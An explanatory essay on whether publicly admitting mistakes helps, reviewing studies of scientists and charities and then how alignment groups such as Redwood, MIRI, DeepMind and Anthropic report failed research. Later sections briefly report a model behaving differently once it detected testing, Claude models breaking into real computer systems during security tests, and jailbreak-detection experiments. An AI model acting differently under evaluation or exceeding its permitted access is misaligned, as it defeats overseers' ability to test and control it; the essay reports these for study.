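People who favor admitting errors publicly tend to claim that it raises trust in the person, preserves trust in the finding and improves later work. Most of the evidence comes from research on scientists, and it supports a weaker version of the first claim. Scientists who admit an error are usually judged more favorably than those who deny it, but not always more favorably than those who say nothing. Few studies have asked whether people still believe the finding, and hardly any have checked whether later work improves.

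### How people judge scientists who admit an error

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another lab had failed to reproduce a finding. For about half of them the finding was their own, and for the rest it was someone else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then wrote online either "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or that they still thought the effect was real. Participants rated the damage to that scientist's reputation from 1 to 5.

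Those judging someone else gave an average rating of 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after a refusal, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The largest gap was in their suspicions about the original study, such as whether the scientist had used questionable research practices. Admission made no clear difference to how they rated the scientist socially, for instance as a possible collaborator.

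Scientists who imagined the failed replication as their own expected much more damage, with an average rating of 2.87, compared with 2.24 among those judging someone else. They also expected an admission to make almost no difference. So they overestimated the harm, and the overestimate was about twice as large as the reduction in harm from an admission.

The experiment had no version in which the scientist said nothing, so it can't show whether admitting helped or refusing hurt. Many participants came through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been overrepresented. Some may have answered as they thought a good scientist should.

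Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. Respondents judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to replication evidence than by whether their first result was true. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* suggests that researchers may be right to fear for their reputations. Both views could be right, since a failed replication can harm a reputation even if a good response limits the damage.

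The general public seems to react similarly. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, showed 337 German speakers an interview with a fictional psychologist, who volunteered either that he now doubted one of his old studies or that the study had no weaknesses. Readers rated him higher on integrity and benevolence when he expressed doubt, but not on expertise or the credibility of his future research.

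In a 2016 experiment by Hendriks and colleagues, as summarized by Altenmüller and colleagues, people rated a science blogger who admitted an error as less expert than one who didn't, but higher in integrity and benevolence. The blogger had overgeneralized some results in a post, which may have looked like carelessness that could happen again. The fictional psychologist said he doubted his study because of what he now knew about methods, so his admission may have made him look more competent. If this explanation is right, an organization will lose less standing if it describes what it learned from a mistake than if it only admits the mistake.

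In a second study, Altenmüller and colleagues added a neutral version in which the psychologist said nothing about doubts. The 288 participants in this part gave these average ratings on a six-point scale:

| Rating | Denied having doubts | Said nothing about doubts | Expressed doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

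Denial lowered every rating. Ratings showed no statistically significant differences between expressing doubts and saying nothing. The second comparison is more relevant to a mistakes page, because an organization that leaves an error off its page usually says nothing about it rather than denying it.

In five later experiments, which the University of Houston publicized in January 2026, Fetterman's team had a total of 2,420 Americans read a made-up news article about a professor whose finding had failed to replicate. In the experiments that measured trust, participants trusted the professor more if the professor admitted being wrong than if the professor refused to or said "no comment". In the last experiment, which had 264 participants, they also trusted the professor more after an admission than when nobody had asked for a response.

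So admitting a mistake worked better than silence in this research but not in the German study, probably because readers of the news article already knew about the failed replication, while readers of the interview had no reason to suspect a problem until the psychologist mentioned one. Admission probably helps most when the error is already public, as it was in GiveWell's 2007 marketing scandal. But most entries on the three lists concern errors that few readers would otherwise have heard of.

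The professor benefited from the admission, but it had no reliable effect on trust in science, psychology or medicine. In the last experiment, it slightly lowered support for government funding of science compared with the version in which nobody had asked the professor. This effect was small and didn't appear for psychology funding, so it may be noise.

In the German research, promising to change had a much larger effect than admitting doubt. In the first study, the psychologist also discussed reforms such as sharing data and registering plans in advance. Readers rated the credibility of his future research at about 4.2 whether he said he would adopt some or many of these reforms, and at about 2.9 if he said he would adopt none. In the second study, 322 people rated a researcher who promised reforms at 4.31, one who was undecided at 3.76 and one who refused at 3.46.

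Readers in these experiments gave researchers credit for a promise before anyone could know whether it would be kept, and they gave as much credit for a small promise as for a large one. Most entries on mistakes pages end with a remedy, and readers should worry that an organization could gain the same credit for a remedy it never carries out.

People also seem to like scientists who talk about setbacks. *When Scientists Share Their Struggles* (Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports an online experiment with 1,843 participants on how scientists present themselves on social media. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people identify more with scientists who share failures and see them as warmer, which increases support for science. Stories about the research process had no such benefit. But a failed experiment that a scientist describes online usually hasn't misled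 anyone, unlike a published error that other people have relied on.

### Trust in the finding and in the rest of the work

The closest experimental evidence on whether people still believe the research comes from five studies by Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, with 2,034 participants. They found that describing a scientist as intellectually humble, or willing to recognize the limits of their knowledge, increased both trust in the scientist and belief in the research. However, being described as humble is different from saying that a particular result is wrong. Altenmüller and colleagues asked about the credibility of the psychologist's future research, not the study he doubted.

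Ideally, when an author admits a mistake, readers stop relying on the faulty result but still trust the author's other work. Citation records suggest that something like this happens when scientists report their own errors.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied what happens to an author's earlier papers after a journal retracts one of their articles, matching them with similar papers by authors who hadn't had a retraction. The earlier papers gained an average of 6.9% fewer citations a year than they otherwise would have. The losses affected papers published up to a decade before, but disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

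The economist Clancy reports in *Does Science Self-Correct?* that the retracted papers themselves were cited much less after retraction. That is the right pattern, because other scientists should avoid the bad paper without punishing an honest author's other work.

This is better evidence than the experiments in one way, since it records what scientists did over several years instead of what they said about a fictional colleague. But nobody assigned authors at random to report their errors. Authors who reported theirs may already have been more careful researchers, or may have made more innocent mistakes, and colleagues may have kept citing their other papers for those reasons. Citations are also only a rough measure of trust.

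Whether an error was honest matters too. Azoulay (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, reports joint work with Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger on how a retraction affects scientists' reputations. Eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than less distinguished ones, but only when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct. For honest mistakes, the researchers found no sign that status made a difference, though such mistakes may still have harmed the reputations of both groups.

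Retractions also affect people who had nothing to do with the error. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, examined more than 1,100 cases and found a lasting drop of 5 to 10% in new citations to earlier articles on related subjects. The drop was larger after misconduct than after honest mistakes. Within research teams, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, found that less eminent co-authors lose more after a retraction than eminent ones, who lose little. When a senior researcher admits a mistake, much of the harm may therefore fall on junior colleagues.

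The distinction between honest error and misconduct also limits how far the experiments apply to mistakes pages. Fetterman's team studies people who admit being wrong about a fact or belief. That covers GiveWell's assumption about bed nets, but not the fake names GiveWell's founders used in 2007 or the dishonest emails the Centre for Effective Altruism sent to fill its conference.

### What donors do

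Charities depend on donations, so for them the question is whether donors give less after a confession. The most direct experiments are about fraud, which is much worse than most of what appears on a mistakes page. Willems and Faulk, in *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?* (2019), asked American adults to imagine that they had given $100 the year before to a fictional charity called EarthLove. Participants then said how much they would give this year. The first experiment had 298 participants and described fraud by three board members, while the second had 214 and described one employee misusing the charity's resources. The average gifts were:

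| What participants read | Fraud by board members | Misuse by one employee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about fraud | $94 | $107 |
| Fraud, without saying who disclosed it | $58 | $80 |
| Fraud disclosed by the charity | $76 | $100 |
| Fraud reported by a newspaper | $59 | $67 |
| Fraud disclosed by both | $76 | $55 |

The charity seemed to win back much of the lost money by disclosing the fraud itself, except when a newspaper also reported the employee's conduct. But the groups had only about 40 to 60 people each, their answers varied widely, and the differences between the four fraud groups weren't statistically significant. Willems and Faulk therefore repeated both experiments with 2,371 participants, enough to detect a fairly small benefit. They concluded that voluntary disclosure had little or no effect.

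The experiments tested whether a confession helps once donors know about the fraud. For a charity that could keep an error quiet, the relevant comparison is between donors who read nothing about fraud and donors who read that the charity had disclosed it. In the first experiment, the average gift was $94 in the former group and $76 in the latter, a significant difference of about a fifth. So disclosure can cost a charity money if donors would otherwise never find out, at least when the news is bad enough.

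Records of real charities look more encouraging. Willems and Faulk describe a 2018 study by Harris and colleagues, which found that charities that disclosed a fraud in their annual filings suffered less financial damage. But it isn't clear how many donors had heard about the fraud or read the filings. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency Boosts Donations, Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds* (2019) reports on an analysis of more than 14,000 charity profiles on GuideStar. The link between transparency and donations could easily reflect better management, because a well-run charity is likely to be good at both filling in its profile and raising money.

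A good apology may improve donors' feelings without making them more likely to give. Bennett tested charity apologies that did or didn't fit a person's regulatory focus, which is roughly whether they care more about achieving gains or avoiding losses. People liked and accepted a well-matched apology more, but were no more inclined to donate. The experiments on scientists mostly measure opinions, so they may not show how people would act.

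Donors also differ in how they respond to detail. *Do accounting disclosures help or hinder individual donors' trust repair* finds that disclosures can repair trust among donors who reason carefully about their giving, but don't seem to repair it among emotional donors and can even damage it further. Matthew Hall, an accounting professor, warns in Monash University's *Too little accountability and too much information hurts embattled charities* that too much information can make donors more suspicious. GiveWell's readers probably reason more carefully about their giving than most donors do, so a long list of mistakes may suit GiveWell better than a charity that raises money through emotional appeals.

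A field experiment with real donations supports the idea that donors differ, although it tested their response to good news. The American charity Freedom from Hunger sent some past supporters a letter with a story about one person it had helped, and sent others a version that added scientific evidence of the program's impact. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* reports a sample of 21,643 people. According to *The effect of effectiveness*, the evidence made no difference on average, but people who had made large gifts before were more likely to give again if their letter included it.

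None of these studies measured what real donors give after a charity tells them about an honest error or a disappointing program, which is the case that matters most for a mistakes page.

### Why researchers keep their doubts to themselves

Researchers may not admit errors even if doing so does them little harm. The best evidence comes from the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which began after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed her published results on "power poses". *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project's organizers invited other psychologists to make similar statements.

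The project included only studies that reported a new empirical finding and whose author had lost confidence in the main result. The reason had to be mainly a problem with the theory, design or analysis, and the author had to take responsibility for it. Researchers couldn't take part just because others had failed to replicate their work. The organizers wanted the cases that would be most embarrassing to disclose.

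The project's website drew about 4,700 page views, and public comments were overwhelmingly positive. But between December 2017 and July 2018 the organizers received statements about only six studies. They reopened the call after posting a draft of their paper and received seven more. Together the 13 studies had 1,559 citations, almost half of them to one paper by Simine Vazire.

Vazire wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported and had picked the results that best fit her story. Six other statements described forms of the same problem, known as p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the ones that give the results they want. Christopher Chabris, who had studied chess masters, said that he and his co-author had tried several rules for removing outlying data and chosen an uncommon one that favored their hypothesis. Rohrer and colleagues stress that researchers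 can p-hack without intending to mislead, and some of those who wrote statements hadn't understood the statistics at the time.

Researchers' admissions of mistakes are valuable because outsiders usually can't see the analyses that a researcher ran and left out. Julia Strand found a similarly hidden error in the program for a listening experiment. A faulty timer had lengthened the recorded response times in one condition, which made it look as if watching a pulsing circle reduced the effort of understanding speech. The corrected paper reports that the circle increased the effort.

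The organizers also surveyed 316 scientists recruited through social media and mailing lists. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% weren't sure. About 12% of the sample had lost confidence because of a mistake for which they took primary responsibility, which roughly matches the project's inclusion rule.

Only 17% of the reported cases were on the public record, so more than a third of everyone surveyed had a published finding they no longer trusted and had never publicly said so. Most of the public disclosures appeared in later papers, talks or social media posts with no direct link to the original article. The survey wasn't representative, and people with doubts may have been more likely to answer it, so the true share could be quite different.

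Those who hadn't gone public could give several reasons:

| Reason for not disclosing | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding hadn't attracted much attention | 46% |
| Concern about hurting co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

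Fear for their reputation was the least common reason in this list, although some people may have been reluctant to admit to it. If the answers are honest, telling researchers that admitting mistakes is safe would persuade fewer of them to do it than the experiments might suggest. Rohrer and colleagues put more weight on incentives, because correcting old work takes time from new work, which earns more credit.

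A mistakes page would give researchers somewhere to publish. But the most common obstacle was that they weren't sure they had been wrong, and a page would help with that only if its inclusion rule allowed doubts as well as established errors.

### Later work and longer lists

None of these studies compared the later error rates of people who admitted mistakes and people who didn't. The nearest thing to evidence that admitting mistakes improves later work is an anecdote from the Loss-of-Confidence Project. In 2013 Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. Uri Simonsohn reanalyzed an expanded version of their data and overturned the result, and the three published the correction together in 2014. Silberzahn and Uhlmann say the experience inspired them to give the same data to many independent analysts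 and compare the answers.

That improved their method, but outside criticism prompted the change, and they might have made it without publicly admitting a mistake. 80,000 Hours repeated several of the mistakes on its own list, which is a reason to doubt that writing errors down is enough.

The same case shows that a correction can fail to reach people who later use the original claim. In January 2018, more than three years after the correction, a major German weekly cited the surname finding as if it were still valid. The journalist published a correction within a month. A mistakes page has the same weakness if the organization doesn't also correct the original item, because people who find the old claim may never visit the page.

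These experiments are also very different from a page with dozens of entries. Participants typically read about one fictional person making one admission, then gave their opinions within minutes. Someone who reads all 43 entries on GiveWell's list might admire GiveWell's thoroughness or start to question its competence. A reader who notices the same error recurring may also stop believing in the remedies, which helped trust so much in the German studies. Fetterman's team warns that admission may help less when the stakes are high, and points to evidence that trust in science fell when scientists revised their projections for Covid-19.

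An organization with enough visitors could test whether admitting mistakes costs trust. It could show its mistakes page to a random half of new donors and compare what the two groups give over the next few years.

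## How do alignment researchers report failed work now?

Alignment researchers mostly report failed work in retrospectives, which they post on forums and seldom update. Some of these researchers train models to behave better, for instance by rewarding the answers people prefer. Others test models for dangerous behavior, study what happens inside them, or work on the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason. They work at AI companies, universities and small nonprofits, and many post on two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where colleagues can object in the comments.

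### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, wanted to build a fiction-writing AI system that, as far as anyone could tell, never added an injury to a story. One model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any proposal in which someone got hurt. The injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a future AI system would have to avoid every time.

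Redwood used adversarial training. It paid contractors to look for injurious text that the classifier would accept, trained the classifier on what they found, and had them try again. Some contractors used a tool that suggested replacement words to lower the classifier's score.

In its first report, in 2022, Redwood presented the results as progress towards methods that might make deceptive AI much less likely. But the adversarial training had achieved rather little. About 2.5% of the original data involved an injury. The classifier reduced this to about 0.003% before any adversarial training, partly because Redwood set it so strictly that it rejected over half of all proposals. After adversarial training the estimate was 0.002%, with error bars wide enough that there may have been no improvement. The training did double the time contractors with the tool needed to find a failure, from 13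 minutes to 26.

One reader asked whether the project had worked, because they had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and finding a failure had become only twice as hard. A Redwood researcher replied that they had also hoped for more and wished the post had addressed this question.

Another reader questioned Redwood's claim that its tools made failures about 1,000 times cheaper to find. Redwood had compared $8 of a contractor's time with the $10,000 it would cost to label random samples until a failure turned up. But a contractor without the tools would do much better than random sampling. When Redwood compared contractors with and without the tools, the tools made them about twice as fast, at least at finding mild failures.

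Redwood then published a second, much harsher post. It wrote that it had fallen "well short" of its target, that adversarial training hadn't reduced the random failure rate, and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. It also added two notices to the first post. The one at the top called the post's tone "overly positive", and the one further down partly withdrew the claims about the project's conceptual lessons.

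The second post also contained new evidence against the classifier. After about 40 minutes with the tools, one researcher had written a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of describing an injury. The classifier had also learned very little from the contractors' examples. With an ordinary 50% cutoff, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, although 79% of such examples in the training data described an injury.

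Redwood didn't think it had a clean negative result either, because its own choices might explain the failure. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so most of them wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had slit a throat the day before. It had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools, so they could repeat the same tricks. The classifier also sometimes missed an injury because it was too small to interpret the story correctly. A bigger model would have scored better, but Redwood wouldn't have learned much about alignment from that.

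Redwood's project is evidence that a first attempt with several flaws won't produce a very reliable classifier. It is much weaker evidence about adversarial training in general, which Redwood said it was still excited about.

Readers liked the second post. One later praised Redwood for not doubling down and thought it hadn't made a similar error since. Redwood's readers already knew about the problem, and admissions seem to help most in that case. Another asked why Redwood was ending the project when it had so many ideas for fixing it. Redwood answered that the fixes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that it could learn faster from simpler tasks.

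The notice on the first post is probably the most useful part of the correction, because anyone who finds the old claims will see it.

### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an older nonprofit that has worked mostly on theory. In 2017 it started a research program, largely in private, to find new foundations for AI. Modern AI systems learn by making many small adjustments to a neural network, and nobody fully understands the result. MIRI hoped to find another way to build AI, so that people could follow its reasoning and set its goals.

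At the end of 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by its executive director, Nate Soares, that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because they thought powerful AI might arrive before work at this pace could produce anything useful.

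Soares offered three explanations and didn't choose between them. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Only the first would clearly count as a preventable mistake under GiveWell's inclusion rule.

MIRI did act on its conclusion. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI also decided against a formal fundraiser that winter, though it still accepted donations, because it wanted firmer plans to show donors first. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 on all its work.

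This is a blunt admission for a research group to make about its main project, but outsiders could learn very little from it. MIRI kept most of its research private by default and warned that its published work was unrepresentative of the rest. Readers therefore couldn't check whether the project had failed or help MIRI decide which of the three explanations was right. They also couldn't avoid repeating the work, since they didn't know what MIRI had tried. Most donors had to take Soares's word for it, though Open Philanthropy, which gave $4.38 million that year, may have learned more in private.

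In the same update, MIRI described some of its other research in enough detail for readers to examine it. This included Cartesian frames, a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, which is about how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you are considering. MIRI was most open about the projects it still thought promising, whereas someone reading a record of failures would want the most detail about the projects that failed.

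### Conjecture's first eight months

Conjecture, a London start-up, reviewed its own work in late 2022, eight months after it was founded. It had studied how neural networks work internally, run a program for new researchers and written a policy for handling dangerous information. It concluded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its research hadn't made neural networks easier to understand, and its attempts at coordination hadn't slowed the development of more powerful AI.

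Conjecture judged itself by whether it had solved alignment, a standard so high that failure is a little too easy to admit. Almost every group in the field had failed to solve alignment by the end of 2022, so readers can't tell from the admission whether Conjecture did its work well or badly for a group of its age.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A team at Google DeepMind set itself a much narrower test. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by studying the calculations inside it. Like much of the field, it had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each unit will match an idea a person can recognize.

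Nobody has a list of the ideas a model uses, so it is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead checked whether the technique was useful. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with hard problems, the technique should already make possible something that was difficult without it.

Smith and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to recognize one pattern across the model's internal activity. They expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts, since it is trained on the correct answers. They thought sparse autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful units is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in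 the training data.

Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,850 others from different sources. Many of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The test used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They also added prompts that only look harmful. For example, some asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters, which it can do without helping with the request.

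| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder unit | Failed to fit even the training data | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder units | Worked | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Smith and colleagues worried that the comparison was unfair because they hadn't trained their autoencoders on real chatbot conversations. Retraining from scratch and adding extra training helped about equally, but the extra training closed only about half of the gap. They also gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity in place of the original. The probe did significantly worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder lost information needed for the task.

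The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant details, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team cleaned up the data, which may have helped the linear probe by removing false clues. Smith and colleagues pointed this out themselves, but thought they could probably have found the problem by other means.

The team called the results "disheartening" but said they alone wouldn't have made it change direction. Other researchers had recently found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at related tasks, such as making a model forget something or steering its behavior. Given all this evidence, the team cut back its basic research on the technique and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. It still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for some purposes, such as working out why a model is behaving strangely.

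This is the most informative of the four group reports, because readers can see the rival method and the results on both kinds of prompt. A single task can't settle whether sparse autoencoders work, and Smith and colleagues listed several explanations for the result. Perhaps the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder worked properly and the linear probe found a useful mixture of many concepts. The linear probe is still better for someone who needs to detect harmful requests, whichever explanation is right.

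Smith and colleagues published the work as informal notes because they didn't think it would suit a paper. Alignment researchers at least have forums that take unfinished work, which some scientists in the Loss-of-Confidence survey lacked.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on the team announced a wider change. They had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now chose problems that seemed directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. They measured progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems that researchers can test today as stand-ins for the real goal.

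One of their examples came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior before release and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the DeepMind announcement, explains that the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers then altered the model's internal activity to reduce this awareness and see how the model behaved without it. They did this without fully understanding how the model works.

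Nanda and colleagues wrote that the pragmatic approach had "already shown itself to be more promising". That may be true, but a team that has just changed direction has an obvious reason to think so. The reviewer saw a gap in the plan because a proxy task can stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing. Nanda and colleagues had recommended red teaming the proxies, but the reviewer wanted to know who would do it, when and how.

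A longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for writing openly about changing his mind and added that most people "pivot quietly". If that is right, most of the field's abandoned projects are missing from the public record, and these four groups are unusually open.

### Alex Turner's mistakes page

No alignment research group seems to keep a mistakes page. The closest match is a personal one by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind. Turner modeled it on a page by the blogger Scott Alexander, which had 54 entries by February 2023.

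Alexander takes a broad view of what belongs on a mistakes list. In the 54th entry, he recalls giving 60-40 odds that the drug fluvoxamine treats Covid-19 and arguing that doctors should therefore use it. Later studies found that it didn't work. He says this wasn't exactly a mistake, since a 60% chance meant he could easily be wrong, but that it seemed worth acknowledging. GiveWell's rule would exclude this entry as a failed bet.

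Turner's page has only three entries, two about research and one about wrongly predicting the 2024 US presidential election. The earliest, dated July 2022, concerns reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by giving what they do a score, called a reward. Turner had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about how such systems would tend to behave if they were optimal or close to it. He later decided he had misunderstood what reward does. Training with a reward changes a system's behavior, but it doesn't necessarily make the system pursue the reward.

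Turner's mistake was about which systems his proofs described. He doesn't report errors in the proofs themselves, and a referee who checked only the mathematics could have missed the problem. The loss of thousands of hours is far larger than most losses recorded on the organizations' lists. However, some readers think Turner was closer to the truth before he changed his mind. One argues that models exploit flaws in their scoring because they are pursuing the reward.

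The third entry, from January 2025, is about steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction, such as making them friendlier. Turner expected that a "be truthful" vector could make models more truthful in general. At first, on an early version of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, the vectors raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10%. When the team moved to a newer version, giving the model better instructions worked much better than before. The vectors couldn't beat that, and the project ended.

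Turner says he doesn't know how far to change his views, but he counts the result as slight evidence against his theory of how models work. He also describes how he felt when the bad results came in and how he noticed himself looking for excuses. Losing a bet hurt most, so he made himself say aloud that he had been wrong to be excited about the idea and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been "more right", and he writes that everything was easier after that.

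This may be more useful to other researchers than a formal remedy, and GiveWell's list has nothing like it. Turner's page lacks other features that make GiveWell's list easy to check. Each entry has a single date, and he doesn't explain whether this is when he made the mistake, noticed it or published it, so readers can't tell how long he took to disclose it. He gives a definite remedy only for the election: he plans to read a wider range of news and rely more on polls. The page has only three entries in about two and a half years, so it is closer to a selection of memorable errors than a running record.

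### Retrospectives in 2026

In 2026, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, began publishing a series of posts on what he thinks went wrong across the whole alignment field over the past decade. His main charge is that the field meant to make AI safer faster than it made AI more powerful, but did the opposite.

In the second post, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo traces part of this to the development of ChatGPT. Some alignment researchers at OpenAI had worked on training language models with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Others joined WebGPT, a project that let a model search the internet, partly on the theory that looking things up would make it more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT drew on ideas from the human feedback work and took much of its code from WebGPT. Its launch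 brought many billions of dollars into the race to build stronger AI.

Ngo's evidence is uneven, since some of it comes from published papers and books and some from memory or from conversations with people he doesn't name. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without human feedback. Ngo disagrees, pointing out that people preferred answers from a small OpenAI model trained with human feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times its size that had learned from examples alone.

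He includes a failing of his own in the post. While writing it, he went back to an earlier forum post about the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did this because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he is now horrified by how "sycophantic" he was. Few people would admit to this, and no organization's list covers this kind of error, since it harmed a public debate and nobody else knew about it.

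Ngo names many other people and didn't show most of them the text before he published it. The anonymous auditor of the Centre for Effective Altruism took more care by letting staff read drafts. Ngo did invite corrections, though, and this has had some effect. After the first post, Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong member, complained that Ngo had criticized a funder's errors at length but left out MIRI's. Dai recalled that MIRI had planned around 2013 to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and couldn't find a clear retraction until much later. Ngo disputed how much this mattered, because MIRI meant to work out the theory first, but in his second post he mentioned the plan and referred readers to Dai's comment.

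Another reader doubted that the field had made a mistake, arguing that making AI more powerful may be easier than making it safe, in which case no available strategy would have done much better. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. But he thinks that people who achieve the opposite of what they set out to do shouldn't be trusted with great power, and he wants others in the field to demand honest public conversations about what happened.

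He also names four current strategies that he thinks repeat old errors. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the series, quotes the list in full. One strategy is trusting Anthropic too much, as the field once trusted OpenAI. Another is doing alignment research that closely resembles work to make AI more powerful, especially building AI systems to automate alignment research. Mistakes pages seldom contain warnings about current strategies because organizations usually add an error only after they have stopped defending it.

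Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction much as DeepMind's did, but has explained the change differently. The team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

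Lindsey attributes the change largely to new needs. Models have begun to misbehave in serious ways, and researchers need to find out why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading their output. These are good reasons, but they would apply whether the old research agenda had been going well or badly. The DeepMind team published a disappointing result before changing course, which makes its decision easier for outsiders to assess.

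Lindsey reports one important disappointment, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This finding could be a major entry on a mistakes page, if Anthropic had one. People outside the field could easily miss it because it was published in an update on priorities.

OpenAI and Anthropic also published reports in 2026 about incidents in which their models misbehaved, but these record what the models did, not which research failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) follows up three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It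 says it had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, and it planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a further report, from October, as giving examples of unintended actions by Claude. A mistakes-page entry about the research would also need to identify the training that should have prevented this behavior and what its designers had expected it to do.

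## Would the format work for research agendas?

A public list would be most useful to people who want to know how an agenda ended. When Redwood Research admitted in 2022 that its injury classifier had fallen short, it said it would go on studying adversarial training with simpler tasks. It stopped after several months, having made less progress than it wanted. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised on that work, explained this in a 2023 comment on a critique of Redwood. Anyone who reads only Redwood's two posts on the classifier will think the work was continuing.

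A list would give readers one place to look, and its entries would remain after staff left. By spring 2023 about ten people had left Redwood, and its critics understood that it had never written up much of its research. A dated page also puts some pressure on a group to keep it current, though 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism both let theirs lapse.

Research groups also have a stronger reason than the three organizations to publish failures. A report that a method didn't work may save someone else a year of trying it, while few outsiders can use a report from 80,000 Hours about a broken form. But the failures of a research agenda are harder to list than those of a form or spreadsheet.

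### Failed bets

GiveWell's inclusion rule leaves out failed bets, and much failed research is probably of this kind. Suppose a funder backs ten agendas that each have a 20% chance of success. It should expect eight to fail, and the chance that all ten fail is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

So a funder that had judged every agenda correctly could easily see ten failures in a row. The 11% figure holds only if the agendas succeed or fail independently. Alignment agendas often share assumptions, and if all ten depended on a single idea, the chance of ten failures would be 80%.

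Writing down the odds before the work starts is the best way to make failures count for or against someone's judgment. Suppose a funder gives each of ten agendas a 20% chance of success, while a skeptic gives each only 5%. All ten would fail about 60% of the time if the skeptic is right (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599) and about 11% of the time if the funder is right (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), so ten failures are about 5.6 times as likely under the skeptic's odds. A single failure is only about 1.2 times as likely (0.95/0.8), so it is almost no evidence about who is right. Most groups run too few agendas for their own record to provide much evidence, but a list covering the whole field might.

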